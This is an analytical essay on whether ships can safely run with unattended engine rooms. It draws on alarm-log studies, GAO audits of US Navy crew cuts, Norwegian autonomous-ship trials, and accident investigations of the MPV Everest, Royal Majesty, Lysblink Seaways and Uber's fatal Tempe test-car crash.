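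An alarm at night doesn't always wake an engineer. The engineers may already be at work because the ship is in port or manoeuvring. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that alarms on one ferry clustered in port and near the shore, with fewer in the open sea, where engine rooms are more likely to be unattended. Engineers can also take turns having the alarm sound in their cabins, but this helps less on a ship with few engineers. If two engineers on the chemical tanker alternated nights, each would still have an alarm on almost half of all nights.

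Few of these alarms can have signalled a serious fault. An average of 67% means about 245 nights a year with an alarm. Even if a ship had a hundred faults a year that needed action, ten times as many as the imaginary ship, only about 33 would occur between 10 pm and 6 am.

On an attended ship, the same alarms would reach an engineer who was already awake. Without a watch, alarms that would have been only a nuisance wake the people who have to diagnose the next real fault. But an engineer with a four-hour watch in the early hours is up every night, and one short alarm may be less disruptive than that. Engineers on the two quieter ships probably slept better than they would have with a traditional watch. For the other three ships, it depends on how many times a night the alarm sounded and how long each call took, which the published figures don't include.

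### More alarms than anyone can read

IEC 62682, an alarm standard for onshore industries such as chemical plants and power stations, recommends no more than ten alarms in any ten minutes, on the grounds that an operator can't deal with more. None of the 11 ships stayed within that limit. A cruise ship had the highest peak, with 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, or nearly eight a second. That ship was not approved for unattended running. The five ships that were had peaks of 21 to 282. News reports often put the 4,691 next to the figure for disrupted nights, which makes the problem in unattended engine rooms look more extreme than it was. Still, 282 alarms in ten minutes is about one every two seconds, which is too fast for anyone to read, understand and act on them.

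Crews also seem to stop noticing how many alarms they get. According to Lloyd's Register, one large cruise ship averaged 105 engine-room alarms an hour, but its engineers estimated 22. On the bridge, researchers counted 163 alarms during a night passage of under three hours through the Strait of Gibraltar. The officers on watch guessed between 50 and 70, and had mostly navigated by looking out of the windows.

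The survey answers are consistent with the logs. In the survey, 38% of the engineers said that during large faults and other demanding moments they *always* had to acknowledge alarms without time to read them, and 15% said this never happened. On one ship the system let the engineers acknowledge only one alarm at a time, so in an emergency two of them had to stop all other work to silence the alarms, and a small offshore ship with an unattended engine room may have only two engineers.

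Officers said that 29% of the ten most typical alarms they could recall required them to do anything. In a British survey of onshore control rooms in the 1990s the figure was 26%, so ships are not unusual. The figure for ships may be too high, since people presumably remember useful alarms better than useless ones. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) reports that crews judged fewer than 10% of all alarms worth acting on.

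A fault that sets off no alarm leaves no entry in the log, so the study's 40 million logged events can't reveal any missed faults. The study can show how the alarms burden the crew, but not whether the sensors detect what a watchkeeper would.

### How silencing an alarm can hide a fault

The study describes one way false alarms lead to misses. Most alarm systems give the engineer separate controls for silencing the sound and acknowledging the alarm. For example, a fuel tank might have a faulty temperature sensor whose reading keeps drifting over the limit and back.

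If the engineer acknowledges each alarm, the system closes it when the reading returns to normal. The next time the reading crosses the limit, perhaps a minute later, a new alarm sounds. If the engineer only silences the alarm, it stays open, and the system treats the next crossing as part of the same alarm and makes no sound. This is a great relief to a tired engineer, but it also means that no alarm will sound if the tank later overheats.

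Schliemann-Haug and colleagues found that crews on one cruise ship silenced many alarms without ever acknowledging them. During another observed departure, according to Lloyd's Register, the log recorded 106 alarms but the observers noticed only 42. The watchkeeper silenced 34 of those 42 as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The 64 alarms the observers missed had either sounded at the same time as something else or come from alarms that someone had silenced earlier and never acknowledged. Engineers told the researchers that silencing was common practice, and some crews also physically bypassed alarm circuits.

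A silenced alarm has the same effect as a sensor stuck at a normal reading, except that the crew created the fault with a control that works as designed. The failure analysis and acceptance tests may not cover this fault. A yearly test may not find it either, because engineers would presumably clear the list of open alarms before the surveyor arrived.

Silencing even a small share of alarms can make the monitor worse than the old watch. On the imaginary ship, the monitor missed 2% of faults and could miss up to about 4.5% before it became worse. If the crew had silenced 3% of its alarm points, and faults were spread evenly across all the points, the miss rate would rise to 4.9%. The true effect could be larger, because an alarm that keeps sounding often belongs to equipment already running close to its limits.

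False alarms can lead the crew to switch off part of the monitor, so lowering the alarm threshold to catch more faults could result in catching fewer. However, the direct evidence that crews silence alarms comes from cruise ships and interviews, and nobody has published counts of silenced alarms for the five unattended ships.

### A week spent on the worst alarms

On average, a ship's ten most frequent alarms accounted for 39% of its total, though the share ranged from 12% on one cruise ship to 90% on the unattended ferry. IEC 62682 recommends no more than 5%. One cruise ship's spa pool treatment plant set off 97,215 alarms in the engine control room during 2023, an average of 266 a day. An engineer said the plant's alarms sometimes came so fast that operators took turns sitting and muting them.

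The owners of that ship invited one of the researchers aboard to see how much the crew could improve in a week. They worked on the ten most frequent alarms of the previous six months and dealt with six in that time. Those six had produced 101,925 alarms, about 21% of the total. The owners later fixed the other four, which had produced 121,600, or about 27%.

That total is the "almost 50 per cent" reduction in the 2026 press release. It is an estimate, not a before-and-after count, and it assumes that the ten alarms never sound again and that no others take their place. The ship's own history is a reason for caution, because the most frequent alarm in the later list, from the ballast water treatment system, was not in the top ten in 2023. Lloyd's Register says that the same approach showed a 32% cut to be achievable on a second cruise ship in its first week.

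Some of the ten alarms needed only a tank topping up. Two temperature alarms in the steam plant sounded about 90,000 times during 2023 because somebody had installed valves the wrong way, which made the automatic controllers do the opposite of what they should. Something did need attention, but the crew had heard these alarms so often that they no longer meant anything to them. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues traced nearly all of the ten to poor commissioning and tuning, which tests on a new ship ought to catch.

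The crew fixed them with ordinary engineering skills and no new technology, but the work took time, which Lloyd's Register says managers have to provide. This is a problem for a ship with a reduced crew, because its engineers would benefit most from quiet nights but have the least spare time to look for a misfitted valve.

A better remedy is to avoid installing useless alarms. Onshore plants commonly review every proposed alarm and have designers rework any that fail certain criteria. Schliemann-Haug and colleagues cite a comparison, which they describe as anecdotal, at one manufacturing site where newer units had gone through this review and older ones mostly hadn't. The newer units had 40% more measuring points but averaged only about one alarm every ten minutes in steady running, while the older ones had up to 20 times as many alarms. IMO's code on alarms sets no numerical limit on the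 total alarm load on a crew, at the design stage or afterwards. That may change. Lloyd's Register's *From research to regulation* (2026) reports that an IMO sub-committee is setting up a group to work on the subject, and that a performance standard for alerts in engine control rooms is under discussion.

### The Navy's smaller crews

Alarm logs provide evidence about alarm calls to the cabin, but little about the rest of a reduced crew's work. The US Navy's experience is more useful for that. In October 2001 the Navy began "optimal manning", an initiative to find out whether its surface ships could do the same work with fewer sailors. *Military Readiness* (2010), a Government Accountability Office (GAO) audit for Congress, examined the results on cruisers and destroyers.

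The Navy sensibly started with trials on one cruiser and one destroyer, which included studies of individual jobs. In March 2004 it applied the lessons to the rest of both classes. Between 2001 and 2009, the average number of enlisted sailors the Navy calculated it needed fell by about a fifth, from 383 to 301 on a cruiser and from 324 to 259 on a destroyer. The number assigned fell by 15% on cruisers and 17% on destroyers.

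Much of the reduction in crews had nothing to do with the trials. The Navy calculates crew size with a computer model that combines the estimated hours of work on a ship at sea with standards for how much work a sailor can do. In February 2002 the Navy raised the model's standard working week from 67 hours to 70. That change alone cuts the calculated crew by about 4% without removing any work. The Navy also reduced an allowance for setup and cleanup from 30% to 15%, and a general productivity allowance from 20% to between 2% and 8%.

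GAO found no evidence that the Navy had done the analysis its own rules required for these changes. Officials said they had changed the standards to reduce the calculated crew sizes to the number of positions the Navy was already funding, because ships had long sailed with fewer people than the model calculated. They also cited a 2001 study of the working week, but it covered only one ship, and its authors had said not to use it to lengthen the week on others.

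The model also left out work in port, on the old assumption that ships are busier at sea. Sailors on the 11 ships that GAO visited said work in port was growing. Guard duties had increased, and repair centres ashore had lost staff and passed work back to the crews.

### How far automation was the reason

The 2001 trials had two stated methods: changing the watches and making better use of technology on board. GAO's examples are mostly changes to the watches. The Navy stopped posting lookouts on the port and starboard sides in typical conditions at sea, and merged several watch stations into one. The changes to the model's standards involved no technology. GAO didn't divide the cuts by cause, so we can't tell what share of the sailors cut were replaced by machines.

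Optimal manning is therefore weak evidence about whether monitors can do the watchkeeper's job. It is much better evidence about the fourth premise of the case for cutting the watch, which is that the remaining crew can do all the other work. A shipowner can make the same mistake as the Navy, which counted the hours saved on watch but overlooked the maintenance, training and repairs that the same people did off watch.

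GAO's *Military Personnel* describes an earlier project that relied more on design, a planned destroyer called the DD(X), for which the Navy set a goal of about 70% fewer crew than on the previous class. GAO estimated that this could save about $18 billion over the life of 32 ships. A later GAO audit, *Navy Force Structure* (2017), found that the crews of the Navy's new classes had grown as the Navy gained experience operating them, which suggests that operating a ship is a much better guide to the crew it needs than a designer's forecast.

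### What happened to the ships

The sailors GAO interviewed in 2010 believed that the cuts were damaging their ships. The official records at the time were less clear. This table combines GAO's figures for crew size, ships that inspectors found unfit for sustained combat operations, and mishaps involving serious injury or at least $200,000 of damage:

| Year | Enlisted crew, average cruiser | Enlisted crew, average destroyer | Ships unfit / inspected | Serious mishaps |
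|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 352 | 305 | 1 / 12 | 3 |
| 2004 | 347 | 307 | 0 / 10 | 5 |
| 2005 | 328 | 292 | 0 / 9 | 6 |
| 2006 | 322 | 284 | 0 / 11 | 7 |
| 2007 | 310 | 262 | 0 / 17 | 3 |
| 2008 | 306 | 247 | 3 / 17 | 3 |
| 2009 | 291 | 240 | 3 / 9 | 7 |

The crews shrank slowly because, as a Navy official told GAO, the Navy waited for sailors to move on and then didn't replace them. Any harm from smaller crews should therefore appear late in the period.

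GAO was right to see no trend in the mishaps, since the numbers are small and go up and down. But it seems too cautious in declining to call the six unfit ships of 2008 and 2009 a trend because there were so few inspections. If the seven failures had fallen at random among the 85 inspections, six or more would have landed in the last two years only about three times in a thousand. That probability is too low because the dividing line was chosen after seeing the results, but the cluster still looks like more than chance.

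Smaller crews may not have caused the decline. The ships were also getting older, the repair centres ashore had shrunk, and in 2003 the Navy had replaced a six-month course for new officers with a set of computer discs. GAO also found no decline when it averaged the scores in the 17 categories that inspectors had used throughout. But those scores may be too high, because crews that had once prepared for inspections alone now needed help from sailors from other ships.

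In 2010 the Navy concluded that optimal manning had harmed readiness, and it began to put sailors back. By 2017, GAO had found that the Navy saved on personnel for most classes of ship, but that higher maintenance costs offset the savings and the maintenance backlog grew. Navy officials blamed smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors. GAO did not isolate the effect of crew size. Both costs and backlogs kept rising for most classes after the initiative ended, even though crew sizes had partly recovered. Other causes may have mattered more, or skipped maintenance may take years to raise costs.

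GAO's *Right-Sizing Navy Ship Crews* (2017) cites a Navy study that found sailors working up to 20 hours a week more than they were supposed to. After a wider workload study in 2018, the Navy changed the standards in its crewing model and began to count work in port. According to GAO, these changes raised the required crew of a DDG 51 destroyer by 32, or about 10%, and that of an LPD 17 transport ship by 23, or about 6%. The destroyer increase restores about half of the 65 positions lost between 2001 and 2009.

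### Tired watchkeepers

Those increases are in required positions, which the Navy has not always filled. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2021) found that the surface fleet's shortfall of enlisted sailors against requirements grew from 8% in October 2016 to 15% in September 2020. The Navy had tracked its crews against funded positions instead of required ones, which made the shortfall look smaller.

GAO also surveyed officers in 2020 about their most recent deployment and estimated that 14% had slept the recommended seven hours or more a day, while 67% had slept five hours or less. According to Navy data, prolonged lack of sleep can impair a sailor about as much as being drunk. The Navy had adopted a fatigue policy in 2017, after two fatal collisions that it attributed partly to fatigue, but ships had applied the policy unevenly.

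Little had improved two years later. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2023) reports that sailors in the surface force averaged 5.25 hours of sleep, although the standard was to give them at least 7.5 hours for it. In a Navy survey, the two leading causes of poor sleep were workload and uncomfortable mattresses. As of January 2026, the Navy had put an office in charge of fatigue and expected to have a management plan by September 2027.

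Small crews get tired, which is a reason not to cut them. But an officer on five hours of sleep also keeps a worse watch than regulators assume when they compare an automated ship with a fully attended one. If real watchkeepers are this tired, a monitor doesn't have to perform as well to match them. The survey covered naval officers in general, though, and merchant engineers may sleep better or worse.

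### From five to three in Norway

The most favourable record comes from the Norwegian shipowner whose regulator let it cut a crew from five to three. Von Ah told Congress that Norway requires an autonomous ship to be at least as safe as a conventional one, and that its maritime authority works with owners to test the technology and adjusts its requirements as results come in.

GAO didn't name the owner, but the numbers match those of the *Yara Birkeland*, an electric container ship that carries fertiliser along the Norwegian coast. Kongsberg, which supplies its technology, says the crew was five at launch, is now three, and will be two when the technician moves ashore. Yara, the fertiliser company that owns the ship, reports that the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage under human supervision in March 2023. The three people aboard supervise it, partly because the rules require them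 to.

This is close to the US Coast Guard's approach. The Navy did the reverse, changing the standards in its model and then looking for the consequences.

However, the ship has an easy job, so success there is weak evidence about a tanker in mid-ocean. It makes an 11-nautical-mile voyage, which takes about an hour, two and a half times a week on average. That comes to about 130 hours under way in a year, which a merchant ship on an ocean crossing reaches in less than six days. A year without an incident on that schedule is statistically compatible with a true average of up to three incidents a year. The ship also has no diesel engine to lubricate and is never far from help.

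The engineer's work has also moved ashore. In 2024, Kongsberg described a trial, overseen by DNV and the Norwegian regulator, in which one chief engineer looked after the *Yara Birkeland* and two electric barges from a control centre ashore. *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land*, by SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute involved in the project, reports that three ships now sail without a chief engineer aboard and one person ashore oversees all three. The next steps would be to move the navigator and then the captain. One of the barges, the *Marit*, still carries two people while it awaits final approval to sail without a crew.

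An engineer ashore can be awake, rested and on duty when an alarm sounds, whereas one on board may be asleep. But an engineer ashore can't smell hot insulation or tighten a leaking joint, and may have to deal with three ships at once. SINTEF says that if several ships have trouble together, another team ashore takes over some of the responsibility. That works as long as the cause, such as a failed communications link, doesn't affect both teams.

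### Comparing accident rates

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of accident rates between ships with attended engine rooms and ships with unattended ones. Neither Lloyd's Register's study nor GAO's audits contain one, and the Norwegian trials are far too small to provide one.

Such a study would be large but not impossible. As an invented example, suppose that one attended ship in a hundred has a serious engine-room accident each year, and that leaving the engine room empty doubles the rate. Researchers would need about 2,400 ship-years of each arrangement, or 480 ships of each kind over five years, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the increase were only 20%, they would need about 43,000 ship-years of each.

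Finding enough ships would be easier than comparing them fairly. Ships approved for unattended running may be newer, better equipped or in different trades. Even on those ships, the master can order a continuous watch when conditions are dangerous, so the engine room would be staffed during many of the riskiest hours. A simple count of accidents could then make the watch look harmful. Researchers would have to know whether anyone was on watch at the time of each accident, and how many hours the ship had run with and without a watch in similar conditions.

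Modern attended ships have most of the same alarms as unattended ones, so comparing the two would measure only what the watch adds to the monitor. Testing whether the monitor is better than a watch alone would require older ships that had a watch but no monitor, and those have mostly been scrapped.

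## Accidents in which an alarm or a watchkeeper failed

Without accident rates to compare, the next best evidence comes from investigations of single accidents. Official investigators can read alarm logs, listen to recordings from the bridge and interview the people involved, so they can often establish to the minute what a monitor did and how the watchkeeper responded. On the supply ship *MPV Everest*, software had shut off an alarm that kept sounding. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, an alarm used the same inputs as the instrument it checked. The crew of the cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* hadn't switched on the alarm that detects an incapacitated officer. Uber, the ride-hailing company, had taken the second person out of a self-driving test car and disabled the car's automatic emergency braking.

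### The tank alarm on the *MPV Everest*

On the morning of 5 April 2021, the *MPV Everest* was crossing the Southern Ocean from Antarctica to Tasmania with 109 people aboard when its engine room caught fire. The ship was approved to run with the engine room unattended, but its engineers always kept a watch, partly because there were too many alarms to do without one. A watch was therefore being kept when the fire started. The times below come from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report *Engine room fire on board MPV Everest* (2023).

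| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:26 | The chief engineer starts pumping fuel into a settling tank, where dirt and water sink to the bottom, and leaves the control room |
| 10:02 | The tank reaches 85% and its high-level sensor responds, but no alarm sounds |
| 10:18 | The tank reaches 90% and starts to spill into a drain tank, as designed |
| 10:31 | The drain tank's alarm sounds, and somebody silences it |
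| 10:53 | Fuel probably starts to overflow from the settling tank's air pipe |
| 10:58 | People on the bridge see flames |
| 11:06 | The ship loses power, which stops the pump |

The settling tank's alarm had been triggered the evening before, when the ship was rolling and fuel sloshed up to the sensor three times in about 20 minutes. An engineer could silence an alarm by acknowledging it, but also had to accept it to close it. If a reading crossed its limit a third time with the first alarm still open, the software labelled the reading "Abnormal" and stopped monitoring it until somebody accepted the alarm. Nobody accepted it, so the alarm did not sound at 10:02.

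Lloyd's Register had found cruise-ship crews silencing alarms in a way that hid later faults. On the *Everest*, the software isolated some readings automatically. The engineers knew this and sometimes left alarms unaccepted to get some quiet. ATSB counted 197 engineering alarms on 4 April, about 30 of which ended with the software isolating a reading. The agency thought the feature was arguably a reasonable defence against alarm fatigue, but the ship had no procedure for restoring isolated alarms before a job that depended on them.

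A short delay, like the one the Coast Guard allows for sloshing boiler water, would have been a better defence against false alarms. According to the log, the first two false alarms lasted 13 seconds each, and the tank took 15 minutes to fill from the alarm level to the overflow. A half-minute delay would probably have been enough.

The automatic transfer system would have stopped the pump when the tank was 80% full, but it didn't start refilling the tank until it was half empty. The chief engineer thought this left the fuel too little time to settle, and transferred it by hand instead. That was safe only if somebody watched the level, but the chief engineer went to repair a generator in the other engine room and told nobody that the pump was running.

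Fatigue probably explains the lapse. The ship had sailed with two second engineers instead of the planned three, and one of the two then became unfit for watchkeeping. The chief engineer had therefore kept a 12-hour watch every day for 40 days while also running the department, and had been awake for 25 to 30 hours when the fire started. Using a fatigue model, ATSB estimated that lapses of attention were 8.5 times as likely as usual. The official rest records did not show any of this because they listed 6 pm to 6 am as rest every night, including the night after the fire.

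The crew had a second chance to prevent the overflow when the drain tank alarm sounded at 10:31, 22 minutes beforehand. With the engine room in attended mode, tank alarms sounded only in the control room, and both engineers on watch were elsewhere. The chief engineer heard alarms and somebody silencing them. The ATSB couldn't establish who it was, but thought it was probably the chief electrician or a rating, neither of whom was a watchkeeper. The crew had come to accept others silencing alarms because it let the engineers get on with repairs. According to the ATSB, an engineer on watch should have understood the drain tank alarm at once.

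Two older faults, neither covered by an alarm, allowed a full tank to cause a fire. The heater meant to keep the drain tank's deck vent free of ice had a wrongly wired thermostat, so ice probably blocked the vent and the fuel backed up. The fuel then escaped through the settling tank's air pipe, which ended inside the engine room's ventilation casing. International rules required the pipe to end somewhere safe, but the owners had asked for it to end inside the casing to prevent icing, and the classification society Bureau Veritas had approved the plans.

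The automatic fire-fighting system did much better than the crew. A flame detector responded at 10:58:21, and the water mist started 17 seconds later without an order. Thirty-five minutes later, the master, who wrongly believed that the ship used carbon dioxide, was still trying to account for everyone before releasing it. The crew had not held an engine-room fire drill for four months. If the system had needed a human command, the fire would probably have had much longer to grow, and the nearest suitable rescue ship was three or four days away.

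### The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm

The *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 1997) traces the accident to a cable that came loose from the ship's GPS antenna about 52 minutes after departure. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its heading and speed. The estimate did not account for wind or current, which pushed the ship 17 miles off course over the next day and a half. It ran aground near Nantucket at 10:25 pm on 10 June. Nobody was hurt, but the accident cost about $7 million.

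The receiver detected its own failure, chirped for one second and displayed two small abbreviations, but it was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. It could also have triggered a loud external alarm, but the installer hadn't connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot wasn't programmed to read that mark because its manufacturer expected a failed receiver to send blanks or a frozen position.

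The officers relied on a different alarm, built into the autopilot, which calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded the alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. That is a good check on a working GPS receiver. But once the receiver was using dead reckoning too, both devices, though separate and running separate programs, calculated the ship's position from the same compass and speed sensor. Their positions therefore agreed however far the ship drifted.

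The officers had learned to trust this alarm because brief losses of GPS signal were common and usually set it off. The NTSB describes how a backup can come to replace the primary check, as it did here when the officers waited for the alarm instead of reading the receiver's display. A depth alarm might still have prevented the accident, but somebody had left it at zero, the setting for use in port. At its usual setting of three metres, it could have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the ship grounded.

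The failure lasted through all or part of nine four-hour watches, shared among three officers. The watches were far from independent checks. Every officer plotted the ship's position each hour, as the master required, but used figures from the same GPS receiver, so the plot on the chart always agreed with the display. If the watches had been independent, and the officer on each had had an even chance of noticing, all nine would have missed the failure only about once in 500 such cases. A second radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have shown the error. Two officers said they had compared the two systems from time to time, but the NTSB concluded that nobody had made a deliberate cross-check.

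On the last evening, the chief officer saw a buoy on the radar about where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and mistook it for that buoy. The second officer, who took over at 8 pm, never saw the next buoy but told the master he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When his two lookouts reported a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged each report but did not act on it.

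The NTSB ruled out weather and fatigue as factors. It named the officers' overreliance on the automation as part of the probable cause, along with poor training, poor design and the second officer's failure to act. It suggested that the equipment's 3½ years of reliable service had led the officers to drop the traditional practice of checking two independent sources. The autopilot's manual had warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked perfectly. It proposed automating the supervision as the next step.

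That proposal has some merit. The NTSB thought that an autopilot that compared GPS with Loran-C, and sounded an alarm when they disagreed, might have prevented the accident. This check would have been automatic, but unlike the officers' hourly plot, it would have used independent information. The NTSB also concluded that a failure analysis, like the one US rules require for complex engine-room automation, would probably have exposed the system's weaknesses.

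### The drunk officer on the *Lysblink Seaways*

The *Lysblink Seaways* left Belfast for Norway on 17 February 2015, taking a narrow inshore route along the west coast of Scotland. The chief officer took over the bridge alone at midnight after drinking about half a litre of rum. He missed a turn at 2:12 am, and at 2:32 the ship hit the shore at 13.3 knots. The owner later scrapped it. Nearly three hours after the grounding, the officer's breath alcohol was still almost eight times the British limit for seafarers.

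*Grounding of Lysblink Seaways* (2015), by the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), describes three safeguards that could have caught the watch officer's failure. One was the bridge watch alarm. The officer would have had to leave his chair to reset it, and if he hadn't, it could have alerted the rest of the crew. The owner's rules required it to be on whenever the ship was at sea, but the crew normally used an alarm on the radar instead. That alarm sounded quietly every six minutes, the officer could reset it from his chair, and it had no link to the rest of the ship. MAIB compared it to the snooze button on an alarm clock. The officer was still resetting the radar alarm shortly before the ship ran aground.

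The electronic chart also had an alarm for straying more than 0.2 nautical miles from the planned route, but somebody had silenced it. In places the route passed within that distance of the shore, so the ship could have run aground without exceeding the limit. The last safeguard was a lookout, but the seaman on duty all night was in the deck office because the master thought the owner's rules required a lookout only in poor visibility.

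MAIB thought that if the bridge alarm had been on, the officer would probably have realised earlier that he had missed a turn. That is plausible but not certain, because a man who could keep pressing one button might also have managed to get up and press another. An alarm meant to test alertness has to require something only an alert person can do. The engineers' assistance-needed alarm has a milder form of this weakness, since it checks only that somebody answers.

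The ship had passed its audits. The British authorities had checked the owner's safety management two months earlier, and the owner had inspected the ship the previous September. Neither audit detected the unused bridge alarm or the missing lookouts. The owner banned alcohol on board, but the ship's store regularly restocked spirits, wine and beer, and MAIB found no evidence of the random alcohol tests that the rules provided for.

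Two years later, the same thing happened on the cargo ship *Ruyter*. The master, who had also been drinking, left the bridge empty with the watch alarm switched off, and the ship ran onto an island off Northern Ireland (MAIB, 2018).

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. At least in how it recognised objects, the software was a learned system, meaning it was trained on data instead of following rules written by a designer. Uber was still developing it, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The NTSB adopted its report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in November 2019.

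The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, about 100 metres away at the car's speed, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that the software kept changing its label for her between a vehicle, a pedestrian and "other", and couldn't predict that she would cross because she wasn't at a crosswalk. According to *Blind Spot*, an article on the crash, the software also restarted its tracking of her with each new label, discarding the evidence that she was moving into the car's path. It recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 20 metres away.

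Even then the car didn't brake hard. According to KQED's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. The developers were dealing with false alarms, much as the *Everest*'s engineers were, because a car that brakes for harmless objects such as plastic bags is also dangerous. They relied on the operator to catch what the software missed, but didn't design the system to warn the operator of an emergency. *Blind Spot* describes an alert about a fifth of a second before impact, when the car was already slowing gently, too late to help.

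The Volvo also had its maker's own automatic braking, and Uber had turned that off too. Uber said it was incompatible with the self-driving system at the time, Streetsblog USA reports. In simulations by Volvo, the crash didn't happen in 17 of 20 runs, according to The Express Tribune's *Uber, distracted backup driver cited by NTSB in fatal self-driving crash*. The factory equipment could also check the driver's alertness, but computer control switched that check off, even though inattention was most likely then.

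The operator was looking down at her phone. Police said that she had been streaming a television show, which company rules forbade. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. A person watching the road could have seen what the software failed to identify, so human and machine might have complemented each other well here.

Uber put two operators in each car until October 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the company encouraged them to report colleagues who broke the safety rules. Uber then cut the crew to one, about five months before the crash. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019). A former operator quoted in the AI Incident Database said it was easy to become complacent after long enough with the system,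 and that people working alone were tempted to look at the computer screen to check what the car could see.

According to the safety magazine ISHN, the NTSB found that Uber's managers could review recordings of their operators but rarely did, and that removing the second operator made this weak oversight worse. In that finding, the NTSB didn't claim that a second operator would have prevented the crash. But the second operator had been watching the first as well as the road, and Uber didn't replace that supervision. It had a policy of random checks on phone use, but couldn't show investigators a record of any.

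### Where the case for cutting the watch broke down

Only Uber had chosen to cut its crew while relying on automation. The *Everest* had lost engineers to illness and other personal circumstances, and the other two ships weren't short of people. All four accidents are still relevant to the assumptions behind the case for an unattended engine room, because each involved a monitor that people relied on.

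| Premise | *MPV Everest* | *Royal Majesty* | *Lysblink Seaways* | Uber test car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The monitor detects what the watch detected | Sensor worked, alarm isolated | Main alarm couldn't detect this failure | Watch alarm off, chart alarm silenced | Detected an object, but didn't recognise a pedestrian |
| 2. Someone can respond in time | 22 minutes' warning, no watchkeeper in the room | Many hours | 20 minutes after the missed turn, nobody else on the bridge | 5.6 seconds, operator looking away |
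| 3. The equipment has proved itself and stays reliable | Unresolved faults since commissioning | 3½ good years, then a hidden failure | No equipment fault found | Still under development |
| 4. The remaining crew can do all the other work | Chief engineer doing two jobs | Full crew, poorly trained on the system | Seaman available but not on the bridge | One operator where there had been two |

In each case equipment registered trouble before the damage occurred, but the warning did not reach a person who would act on it. The tank sensor responded, the GPS receiver marked its data as invalid, the *Lysblink*'s chart system had an off-track limit that the ship crossed at 2:11, and the car detected an object. A list of what a ship's sensors can detect therefore overstates what its crew will find out. Acceptance tests check the path from sensor to alarm with every alarm in its intended state,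 so they don't show whether a warning will get through when 30 alarms have been isolated after a rough night.

Lack of time was rarely the problem either. Even the 5.6 seconds in Tempe would probably have been enough for an attentive operator. No one who was alert and had the right knowledge was in the right place. Cutting the watch would not solve this, because an engineer asleep in a cabin is also in the wrong place. But keeping a watch is not sufficient, since all three ships had an officer or engineer on duty throughout.

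The *Royal Majesty* is the hardest case for the Coast Guard's trial period. Its navigation system had worked well for seven times the six months that the Coast Guard typically asks for. That record did not reveal the shared input, and it probably made the officers less careful. Laboratory experiments on over-reliance, one of which the NTSB cited, had suggested that a good record could have this effect.

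A second person on watch helps only if they can see the problem for themselves and the person in charge listens, so we can learn little from the number of people on watch alone. MAIB concluded that a lookout on the *Lysblink* would have been well placed to prevent the grounding. The reasoning is strong, because a sober seaman would have noticed that the officer was drunk. The *Royal Majesty* had two lookouts, who noticed the warning signs and reported them, but the officer trusted his display instead.

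The *Everest* had too many alarms and unrepaired faults to run unattended, but its accident could still support the case for unattended running. ATSB notes that unattended running, when it works, gives engineers rest and more time for maintenance. On the *Everest*, there were so many alarms that people had to stay on watch, and standing watch exhausted the chief engineer. If the ship had had few false alarms and had used its automatic fuel transfer, it might have been safer with nobody on watch that night and a rested engineer in the morning.

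### What accident reports leave out

MAIB noted in 2015 that it had learned of 11 other groundings since 2004 in which alcohol abuse played a part, in addition to one it had already investigated. That is about one a year. We can't tell whether this rate is high, because nobody knows how many ships sailed over the same period with one officer on the bridge, how many of those officers were drunk, or how many had the watch alarm off and arrived safely.

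The same accident reports could be consistent with very different effects of the watch alarm, depending on how often ships sail with it off. Suppose, as an invented example, that the alarm was off in 8 out of 10 groundings. If ships sail with it off on 10% of voyages, a voyage with the alarm off is 36 times as likely to end in a grounding as one with it on. If they sail with it off on 80% of voyages, the alarm makes no difference.

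Accident reports also leave out faults that a monitor or watchkeeper caught. Of 1,000 faults on the imaginary ship with both a monitor and a watch, only the monitor would catch 40, only the watch would catch 10, and neither would catch another 10. If the crew responded successfully to every fault that was caught, an investigator would see only the 10 that both missed. Monitors and watchkeepers would both appear to fail every time, and the investigator could not tell that removing the monitor would lead to four times as many additional missed faults as removing the watch.

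The *Everest*'s water mist is a partial exception, because it worked during an accident that was already serious enough to investigate. If an engineer had looked at the tank level at 10:40 and stopped the pump, there would have been no fire and no public report on the ship's alarm system.

Investigators also have to judge what would have happened otherwise. Volvo's 20 simulations are unusual because they produced a numerical estimate. Most investigators use words like "probably" and "might", and they already know the outcome when they choose them. Knowing the outcome makes a missed clue look more obvious than it did to an officer who had seen hundreds of harmless ones.

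Choosing a main cause is also partly a matter of judgement. The NTSB named the Uber operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green, a specialist in human error, argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after the car had completed the test route 72 times without trouble, so it makes little sense to treat the operator's inattention as the main cause. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, came close to agreeing when he called the failures of both the car and the operator symptoms of an "ineffective safety culture", according to Claims Journal's *Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash Prompts Call for Tighter Oversight* (2019). A count of accidents by probable cause would put Tempe under human error, but a different board could have attributed it to management on the same facts.

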